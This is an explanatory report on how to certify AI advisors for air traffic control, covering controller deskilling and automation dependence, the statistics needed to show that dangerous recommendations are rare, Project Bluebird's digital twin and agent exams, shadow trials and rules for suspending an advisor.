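Low workload can be dangerous, as when drivers look away from the road, because people with little to do find it hard to keep their attention on a system that seldom requires them to act. Air traffic control had this problem before language models. *Monotony in Air Traffic Control* (Straussberger, 2006) combined a field study with simulation to examine boredom and underload, and considered repetitive work as well as light traffic.

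The controller loses situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a controller with situation awareness may notice that one aircraft is climbing, understand that it will pass through another's altitude, and anticipate that the two will meet in four minutes. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen, and asking the controller where the aircraft are and which will need attention.

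Solving conflicts seems to help maintain this awareness. In a 2001 experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman asked experienced controllers either to control simulated traffic or only to monitor it while pilots maintained their own separation. In heavy traffic, the controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored. Willems and Truitt studied the same shift from controlling to monitoring in a 1999 FAA report, *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, out of concern that it might reduce controllers' awareness, memory and vigilance.

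A controller with an advisor is in a better position than one who only monitors automation, because she still makes the decisions and speaks to the pilots. But if she accepts most recommendations after a quick look, she no longer does the reasoning that used to help her understand the traffic as a whole.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris tested how people recover when such help disappears. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, until it failed. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept. They could still report the facts but understood them less well. A controller in that state might know the altitudes of two aircraft without realizing that the aircraft are about to conflict.

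### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern across 18 experiments. For each one, they ranked the versions of the automation by how much they did, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's results. Tau runs from –1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). It averaged 0.51 for performance while the automation worked and –0.34 after it failed and people had to take over. More automation thus tended to improve routine results and worsen recovery, which researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

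In the meta-analysis, the harm seemed much greater when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. For experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was 0.68 in routine use and –0.90 after a failure. An advisor that recommends a climb crosses the same boundary, while a conflict alert stays on the safer side.

The –0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Judging by their published results, only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured recovery after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

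Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that the evidence for the trade-off was weak for complex jobs. They tested its predictions with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test of the trade-off. A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, a common problem when participants are scarce experts.

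Because of this dispute, the size of the effect in a real control room is unknown. But Griffiths and colleagues found faster recovery with less automation in simulated air traffic control, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. An applicant should therefore have to measure the effect with working controllers, and shouldn't be allowed to assume that expertise will prevent it.

### A cockpit trial with an AI assistant

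In autumn 2025, for example, researchers at the German aerospace center DLR tested an AI assistant called AIR-DA as part of the EU-funded project JARVIS. In a cockpit simulator, 21 commercial pilots each flew three situations, once with the assistant and once without it. According to DLR (2025), the assistant followed the radio exchange with air traffic control during taxi and takeoff, supported decisions during the cruise, and helped prepare the landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and measured their workload and situation awareness. They were still evaluating the data when DLR described the trial that November.

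JARVIS is also developing an assistant for air traffic controllers, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, so the same method could be used directly with controllers. Each pilot flew with and without the assistant, which reduces the effect of differences between pilots on the comparison. The eye tracking could show whether pilots stop looking at instruments that the assistant also monitors. But the described design has no session in which the assistant fails after pilots have come to depend on it, and pilots using the assistant for the first time have had no time to lose skill.

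### Bainbridge's argument about skill

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that loss of skill would matter. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But automation removes the practice that keeps people able to take over. Failures also tend to happen in unusual situations, when the operator needs more skill than before. Operators get less practice as a system becomes more reliable, so those running the most reliable systems may need the most training. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated system can rely on skills they learned by doing the work manually, but their successors will not have those skills.

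Losing a skill differs from losing awareness of the traffic. A controller who has stopped following her sector can recover in a few minutes by studying the screen, but this will help much less if she has lost the ability to judge quickly which of two aircraft should turn.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with all the main flying aids off. Even so, the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact.

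The pilots did worse on thinking tasks. The researchers switched off the computer that normally follows the route, so the pilots had to work out from charts and radio beacons where they were and what came next. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practiced it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where they had to break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

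Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after disabling the system that normally announces such failures. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that showed the same split between manual and mental skills. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control skills had lasted well, but their procedures, mental calculation and ability to keep track of position had deteriorated significantly. This is worrying for air traffic control, because controllers' work consists almost entirely of mental skills like these.

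Casner and colleagues had no measurements of the same pilots from before they used automation, so they couldn't determine how much skill each one had lost. They also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills, but people who are easily distracted might make more errors anyway.

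### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. On days without it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

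The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the fall in detection rates remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other changes are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have hurried, and there are no data on how long they spent looking for polyps. Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had been highest, as would be expected if those earlier rates were high partly by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI professor Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

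Detection *with* the software was only 25.3%, also below the rate before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at detection. But if hurried work or different patients lowered detection on all days, they would also explain some of the fall on AI-free days.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used similar software.

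| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Second measurement without AI | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on other days | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% for experienced doctors, 31.9% for the others |
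| Detection without AI afterward | 22.4% | 27.2% for experienced doctors, 36.3% for the others |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also didn't find more polyps while the software was on, so they may never have relied on it.

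Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of searching more than an ability. The Polish result would still be relevant to air traffic control, because an outage would hit controllers who had used the advisor the day before, as the Polish doctors had often used theirs. The controllers would not have weeks to readjust.

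van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, object to treating every lost skill as harm. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people can put their attention elsewhere, and this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills they need when the tool fails or misleads. In their reply, the Polish researchers said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

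There seems to be even less evidence about controllers. No published study appears to have measured the same controllers' unaided skill before and after months of regular AI advice.

### Remedies, tested and untested

Maintaining rarely used skills was a problem long before AI. *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Several remedies could apply to controllers, but the evidence for them is uneven.

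| Remedy | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work or simulation with the advisor off | Keep the skill | Plausible from research on forgetting; nobody seems to have tested a schedule for AI advice |
| The operator's own solution before the advice | Keep the operator thinking | Some support from short psychological experiments; long-term effect on skill unknown |
| Proficiency checks with the advisor off | Detect a loss of skill | Casner and colleagues show that such a test can find weaknesses; a check alone doesn't repair them |
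| Staffing that allows for an outage | Limit the harm from a loss of skill or of the tool | Engineers can calculate the need and rehearse it; it does nothing for skill |

Unaided practice is the most popular proposal, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European transplant society, also recommends it and warns of "never-skilling", where beginners never acquire a skill because the software is always there. But in the 747 simulator, pilots who said they practiced with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for new ones. Controllers should therefore practice with varied and unfamiliar traffic.

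Aviation already limits how long a skill may go unused. American pilots lose the right to fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity. An authority could set a similar limit for controllers who haven't worked without the advisor, although nobody yet knows the right number of months.

Asking controllers for their own solution before showing them the software's could work for conflicts ten or more minutes away. The software could hold back one recommendation in 20 until the controller had entered her own. This would also give the air traffic service a running record of how well its controllers solve conflicts unaided. The dermatology and pathology studies can't show whether answering first helps, because every participant answered first.

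A service that uses the advisor to handle more traffic may have too few controllers when the advisor fails. Suppose a controller can safely handle 12 aircraft alone and 16 with the advisor, and each aircraft spends 15 minutes in the sector. If the advisor fails with 16 aircraft present and neighboring sectors need five minutes to stop sending more, it takes almost nine minutes for the number to fall to 12. The service therefore needs either a second controller who can step in at once or a traffic limit close to 12. A limit of 12 gives up the extra capacity, so there will be pressure to raise it, particularly after a long period without an outage.

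### What certification evidence would have to include

A trial lasting a few hours can show whether the advisor lowers workload and whether controllers lose track of the traffic. It should include a sudden failure of the advisor after a long stretch of normal work. Researchers should ask controllers about the traffic just before the failure, then record how long they take to regain control. Such a trial cannot show skill decay, because participants built their skills without the advisor and a few hours is too short for those skills to fade. Adding more controllers would make the estimate of immediate effects more precise, but it would not show the effects of six months' use.

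The authority would therefore need evidence from two periods. Before approval, the applicant should provide:

- workload in quiet and busy periods, with the separate ratings
- situation awareness with and without the advisor
- recovery after an unexpected failure
- a baseline of each controller's unaided skill in the simulator
- a plan for staffing and traffic limits during an outage

After approval, the service should repeat the unaided test with new scenarios of equal difficulty, for example at three, six and twelve months. It should report trainees' results separately, since they have no earlier skill to rely on. Some control centers should receive the advisor later than others and take the same tests while they wait, because the Polish study could not settle what caused the decline it found. If unaided performance fell at both groups of centers, the cause would probably be something other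 than the advisor.

Each round of tests would need about 680 planted conflicts, or 14 for each of 50 controllers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided detection from 90% of conflicts to 85%. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because results from the same controller resemble each other. The service can collect these results only after controllers have started using the advisor, so the first approval should expire after a set period unless the service delivers them.

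## How much testing would show that dangerous errors are rare enough?

If an advisor gives 500 recommendations a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, it gives a dangerous one about every 200 days. Testers could watch it for months without seeing a dangerous recommendation, and they could easily watch an advisor five times worse for a month without seeing one either. The number of recommendations without a dangerous error that an authority should require depends on the error rate it wants to rule out.

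### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests the advisor on *n* independent cases that represent its future work, and none of the recommendations is dangerous. If the true chance of a dangerous recommendation is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean results is (1 – *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 – *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 – *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly –3. For small *p*, ln(1 – *p*) is close to –*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

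A thousand clean cases therefore support only a bound of 0.3%, which at 500 recommendations a day would still allow three dangerous ones every two days. The advisor may be far better than that, but 1,000 cases are too few to show it. A bound of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean cases, or 600 days of recommendations. Under the same rule, the strictest aircraft target, one failure in a billion hours, requires three billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years.

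Failures during the test raise the bound.

| Dangerous errors in the test | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to support one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |

A developer who finds one dangerous error in 300,000 cases needs to test 174,000 more without finding another to make the original claim. This assumes the advisor stays unchanged, but the developer will want to fix the error.

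### The case against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't show that software meets the strictest reliability targets. One such target allows a system to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers running 10,000 copies of that system side by side would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

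Fixing bugs and extrapolating the trend in failure rates doesn't shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

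In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To expect a billion failure-free hours with even odds, an observer would need to have seen a billion already. The FAA's planned Advanced Automation System for air traffic control had a key computer that was allowed to be unavailable for only three seconds a year.

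Both arguments are sound, but an advisor has the advantage of receiving inputs less often than the software they mainly concern. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny chance of error per input adds up quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that showing a system with ten inputs a second meets their target would take 1.14 million years of testing. With one input a day, and a tenth of a second per test, it would take 1.3 years. They set such cases aside because systems with such infrequent inputs are seldom real-time, and because someone must also check whether each answer is right.

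An advisor might give ten recommendations an hour. One copy of the model would take 17 days to answer 300,000 test cases at five seconds each. If an expert needed two minutes to mark each answer, marking them all would take 10,000 hours, so a program would have to do most of it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point when they returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test setup and the marking program could be trusted. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

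### What earlier evidence can add

Good earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. A Bayesian analysis uses this evidence to form a prior belief about the error rate, then updates that belief with the test results. The danger is that a developer can get the desired answer by picking an optimistic prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this freedom. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, and the calculation then uses the least favorable belief that fits, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that at most one recommendation in a million is dangerous, and the authority wants 95% confidence in a limit of one in 100,000. The least favorable belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance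 that it is just over one in 100,000. Clean tests have to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1:

9 × exp(0.000009 × *n*) = 19.

This gives *n* = 83,000, far fewer than 300,000. With only 50% prior confidence, *n* is about 327,000, so weak earlier evidence does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

For ordinary software, strong prior confidence can come from careful development, mathematical proof, or a realistic chance that a small program contains no faults. There is little such basis for confidence in a language model, since nobody can trace its advice to requirements or credibly claim that it never errs. A supplier's good record is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if ten products from the same process have all succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, or 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product closely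 resembles the old ones.

### Making rare situations common

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of tests needed by concentrating on situations where failures are likely. In importance sampling, testers make those situations more common than in reality. To compensate, they weight each failure by the situation's real probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose an advisor's dangerous errors come mostly when a thunderstorm blocks the usual turn and a third aircraft blocks the climb, a combination that occurs in one situation in 10,000. Testers run 10,000 cases and include this combination in half of them. Each of those cases gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the advisor fails in 50 of them, the estimated failure rate in real traffic is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Testers would need about a million random cases to see one such failure.

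EUROCONTROL's tests of ACAS Xa used the same basic idea. The nine million simulated encounters could represent 30 billion flight hours only because they were all close ones. The method is also used for self-driving cars, but Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such approaches typically need well-supported models of how often situations occur. If the combination of storm and third aircraft is ten times as common as the testers think, the estimate is ten times too low.

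Testers must also choose the right situations to simulate. For collision avoidance, the dangerous situations are easy to guess because they involve aircraft that come close together. A language model might fail on an odd callsign or an unusual order of facts in its input, which no physical measure of danger would reveal. Rare-event simulation can therefore give a good estimate of the risk from known weaknesses, but it is much less useful for finding unknown ones.

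### A lower target for one layer

Butler and Finelli thought one could avoid the problem by accepting a less strict requirement or by giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, but they found neither option very appealing. A less strict requirement is easier to justify for an advisor, because other layers of protection can stop its errors.

Suppose an air traffic service accepts at most one loss of separation caused by the advisor per million recommendations. If controllers catch 80% of dangerous recommendations, up to five in a million can be dangerous, and the developer needs 600,000 test cases without a dangerous error. If the short-term conflict alert then prevents 90% of the remaining losses, up to 50 in a million can be dangerous, and 60,000 such cases are enough.

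These reductions in testing depend on accurate figures for the other layers, which the service has to measure. Multiplying the figures gives the wrong answer if controllers or the conflict alert tend to miss the same situations as the advisor. Someone also has to choose the acceptable number of losses. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that some systems could start operating with a less strict target, provided that everyone treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. That seems better than claiming to meet a strict target without enough evidence.

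### Why clean results from a language model may prove less

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and represent the advisor's real work, and that the system does not change. Each of these assumptions is hard to meet with language models.

Large test sets often contain many versions of the same situation. Suppose testers write 1,000 situations and a program makes 100 variants of each by changing callsigns and altitudes. If the variants of a situation always passed or failed together, the 100,000 results would provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent results, and the bound would be 0.3% instead of 0.003%. When variants are only partly dependent, a common approximation divides the number of results by 1 + (*m* – 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of variants per situation and *r* is the correlation between them. With *r* = 0.5, the 100,000 results are equivalent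 to about 2,000 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this problem by including doubt about independence in a conservative Bayesian claim.

An advisor's answer to the same case can vary randomly between runs. Running it once on each of many new cases still gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, as long as the model's settings are the same as in service. Repeated runs help find cases in which the advisor fails only sometimes, but they don't count as new cases, so 100 runs on each of 1,000 cases can't support the same claim as one run on each of 100,000.

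Leaving operating conditions out of the tests can distort the results more than either of these problems. If thunderstorms affect 2% of live situations and none of the tests, the advisor could pass 300,000 tests without a dangerous error and still give dangerous advice in 2% of live situations. The developer can restrict the advisor to good weather, but this works only if the software or the controller reliably recognizes when the restriction applies.

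Public test material loses value because the model may have seen the answers during training. If an advisor makes no dangerous errors in 1,000 cases, but 600 of them come from published incidents, the other 400 support an upper bound of only 0.75% on the error rate. Private cases also lose value with reuse, because a developer who studies the failures and tries again gradually fits the advisor to that test.

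When the supplier updates the model, the developer can't assume that the old test results still apply. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a small bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. A new language model changes far more than a bug fix does. If the old version passed 300,000 cases and the new one has passed 30,000, the tests directly support a bound of only one in 10,000 for the new version. Salako and Muhammad mention methods that reuse evidence from before a change, but some of these assume that the change was an improvement, which the developer of a system with a new model still has to show by testing.

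Automated tests make a full rerun affordable, and the developer should add new private cases each time.

### Project Bluebird's copy of London's airspace

Britain's Project Bluebird may have built the best existing setting for such tests. NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners are developing AI agents that could one day help and perhaps advise controllers, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*.

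The agents work in a digital twin, a computer copy of a real system that can take in data from it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A researcher picks a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. Once an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin simulates its flight according to the agent's instructions. This largely avoids a problem with replaying recorded traffic, which is that the original controller's decisions have already removed the conflicts.

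Two aircraft of the same type rarely descend in the same way, so the twin draws speed, thrust and drag at random from patterns in past flights. It can also produce a single most likely path. For descending Boeing 737-800s in one week of real traffic, that path's average error was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard aircraft model. An error of 566 feet a minute would still add up to over 1,100 feet in two minutes, more than the vertical separation between aircraft. Tests should therefore use the random paths, to check that an agent stays safe when aircraft don't follow the most likely one.

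The twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so a 30-minute exercise takes 36 seconds and 10,000 exercises take 100 hours. A language model that needed several seconds per answer would slow this down considerably.

The twin doesn't yet cover everything that matters. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and airspace incursions to future work. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, add that the twin can't yet represent holding patterns or conditional instructions. The lack of conditional instructions matters because language models have had persistent trouble with conditions. The researchers are building a structured argument that the twin is accurate enough for training and testing agents, but they do not yet claim to have shown this. Language models have only a supporting role, generating traffic scenarios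 from written prompts. Even for that, the framework requires separate evidence for each model, so results for GPT-5 wouldn't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two programs take a controller's exam

The project has also tested agents against the standard for trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* appeared in January 2026 and reports trials from January and August 2025. The testing framework comes from a five-month NATS course that all new trainees take, with requirements that originally come from the British regulator. Trainees practice on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then do exercises they haven't seen.

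The researchers adapted this for software in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They kept four of the six areas in which trainees get marks, leaving out radio communication and human factors. The agents sent their instructions through a software interface, so nobody tested whether the agents could understand a pilot.

Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon uses an optimization algorithm that repeatedly adjusts planned routes and altitudes in search of safe and efficient ones. Neither agent was a language model. Each handled three 30-minute exercises per round, and a certified assessor then gave the final grades.

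| Satisfactory grade? | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed, because a pass requires satisfactory grades in all four areas. Falcon never let two aircraft get too close, but it failed on safety because trainees must *ensure* separation. Their instructions must keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the controller gives no further instructions.

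Hawk improved after its developers changed it in response to the assessors' comments. For example, it began to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. But both rounds of assessment seem to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

The researchers tested how much the marks depend on the assessor by having at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is far better than chance, but low enough that a borderline result could depend on the assessor. The instructors agreed with each other about as much on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

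In the preliminary study *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), published in November, controllers watched both agents with displays of the aircraft each one considered relevant. The displays helped them diagnose mistakes, such as Hawk treating one aircraft as a threat to another although the gap between them was closing at only 12 knots. The controllers frequently judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and they became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake.

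### Would a pass mean the same for a machine?

Three exercises without a failure provide almost no statistical evidence that failures are rare. The approximation 3/*n* is too inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 63% per exercise. The exam is still useful for trainees because instructors' experience with earlier trainees provides a strong prior. A trainee who can keep crossing aircraft apart in three exercises will generally manage when the callsigns change, and will probably notice when a situation is beyond her.

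Nobody has comparable experience with language models. A model could pass all three exercises and then fail after a change of wording that no person would notice. It might also reproduce the phrases and procedures from its training text without being able to apply them to moving aircraft. Even a person who passes only moves on to more advanced training and isn't ready to control live traffic.

Even a new test for people needs to be checked to see how well it predicts later performance. NATS (2026) announced that it used technology from the digital twin to assess human applicants in autumn 2025. ATC Network's *NATS unveils digital-twin platform for air traffic controller recruitment* notes that the outcomes will become clearer once those applicants have trained and started work. For machines, researchers could compare the exam marks of many agents with their error rates in thousands of simulated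 hours. If high marks reliably went with low error rates, a pass would be stronger evidence that an agent rarely makes errors.

A fail is easier to interpret. If qualified assessors find repeated safety errors in 90 minutes of basic traffic, the agent isn't ready for harder work, even if it scores well on other tests. The exam therefore works well as a minimum requirement, and developers can use the detailed reports to see what to fix.

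### From offline tests to live use

Each kind of test supports different claims, and large numbers in one can't fill a gap that only another can.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Error rates on cases with known answers, including after every update | What happens after the advice, and whether anyone would follow it |
| Simulation | How advice plays out in traffic; rare combinations; controllers' responses, if they take part | Effects of anything the simulator leaves out |
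| Shadow operation | Performance on live data, with its real mix of traffic, errors and delays | How controllers would respond, and how traffic would develop if they did |
| Limited live use | Controllers' behavior in real work, over weeks or months | Very rare errors, and conditions outside the limits |

Shadow operation is good at exposing practical faults, such as late radar data, missing flight plans, and slow answers from the model when its servers are busy. Keane and colleagues plan to have the twin check continuously whether live data is fresh and within the conditions the twin was built for. According to Aerospace America, Project Bluebird's partners were planning a live test for 2026 in which an agent would receive real-time traffic data. They don't appear to have published any results.

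Shadow operation can't measure how advice affects controllers, because they don't see it. The advice can't lead them to accept a wrong climb, stop scanning another part of the sector, or lose time reading an explanation. Even a year of perfect shadow results wouldn't test whether controllers rely on the advice too much.

The advice in a shadow trial doesn't affect the traffic either. Suppose the advisor recommends turning one aircraft left, but the controller has already told the other to climb. The aircraft pass safely, which doesn't show whether the left turn would have worked. The advisor's next recommendation then starts from the traffic produced by the controller's decision rather than by its own advice, so the trial can miss errors that build on each other.

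Researchers can estimate what would have happened by simulating the recommended turn from the recorded positions. Self-driving car researchers similarly simulate what would have happened if a safety system hadn't braked, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the simulation model and may not be definitive. For an advisor, researchers would also have to guess how controllers would have handled the rest of the sector.

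Sample size also limits shadow operation. At 500 recommendations a day, a 90-day trial produces 45,000. If they are independent and none contains a dangerous error, they support an upper bound of about one in 15,000 on the rate of such errors, which is useful but well short of one in 100,000.

Limited live use should therefore begin where an error does little harm, for example in one sector, in light traffic, with a long time budget. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can guide how fast to expand. If the advisor has given 10,000 recommendations without a dangerous error, and there is no other evidence, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 10,000/11,000, or 91%. The chance of another 10,000 without one is only 50%. A service that moved straight from one sector to the whole country would be relying on a much longer error-free run than its record could support. Salako and Muhammad describe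 a related approach for self-driving cars, in which staged deployment limits the early risk while safe operation gradually strengthens the predictions.

### When to stop testing, and when to stop using the advisor

A developer who decides when to stop testing after seeing the results can make a bad advisor look good. Suppose the target is at most one dangerous error in 1,000 cases, and passing requires 3,000 cases without one. An advisor that makes dangerous errors at exactly the target rate has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer makes changes that don't help after each failure, starts the test again, and reports only the successful attempt, the advisor has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

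The applicant should therefore register the number of cases, the definition of a dangerous error and the permitted number of failures before testing starts, and report every attempt. Extending a test after a failure also needs planning, even when it is done honestly. For example, a developer might stop at 300,000 cases if there are no failures, continue to 474,000 if there is one, and to 630,000 if there are two. Each of these tests alone has a 5% chance of passing an advisor exactly at the limit, but the chance of passing at least one of the three is about 9%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring more cases at each step.

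Once the advisor is in use, the service needs a rule for suspending it. Suppose again that the advisor gives 500 recommendations a day and the accepted rate is one dangerous recommendation in 100,000. The service could suspend the advisor if it gave two dangerous recommendations within a fixed 60-day period. At the accepted rate, chance alone would lead to a suspension in about 4% of periods. If the true rate were ten times higher, the service would suspend the advisor in 80% of periods. A stricter rule would catch a bad advisor sooner but would also suspend a good one more often.

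Waiting for dangerous errors is a slow way to notice a problem, so the service should also track more frequent signs of trouble, such as late answers, inputs outside the tested conditions, and a rise in the share of recommendations that controllers reject. The service can run a private set of test cases every day to detect an unannounced change to the model. If the supplier replaces the model, the service should suspend the advisor until the new version has passed its own tests.

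The records need enough detail to support later claims. Salako and Muhammad found that when logs show only that a system failed, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even cautious use of the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An advisor's log should therefore distinguish between missed conflicts, needless recommendations and recommendations that would have created a new conflict. It should also include the dangerous recommendations that controllers rejected. Otherwise, the advisor could get worse without anyone noticing until controllers failed to catch one of its errors.

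## Can independent checks make a fallible model acceptable?

By the rule of three, an advisor working alone needs about 300,000 clean test cases, meaning cases with no dangerous recommendation, to support a limit of one dangerous recommendation in 100,000. If a simpler program checks every proposal and blocks 99% of the unsafe ones, the model only has to keep unsafe proposals below one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 clean cases to support. A test with 300 unsafe proposals would support the 99% figure if the checker blocked them all.

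That saving is a strong reason to rely mainly on software around the model for safety. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should assure the whole system instead of the model, and independently check the model's output wherever they can formally specify correct output. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports trials of this idea, in simulation and in netted cages, with drones that took orders through a language model. The safeguards that the model could not affect worked in every trial, but the one that depended on the model failed in at least one.

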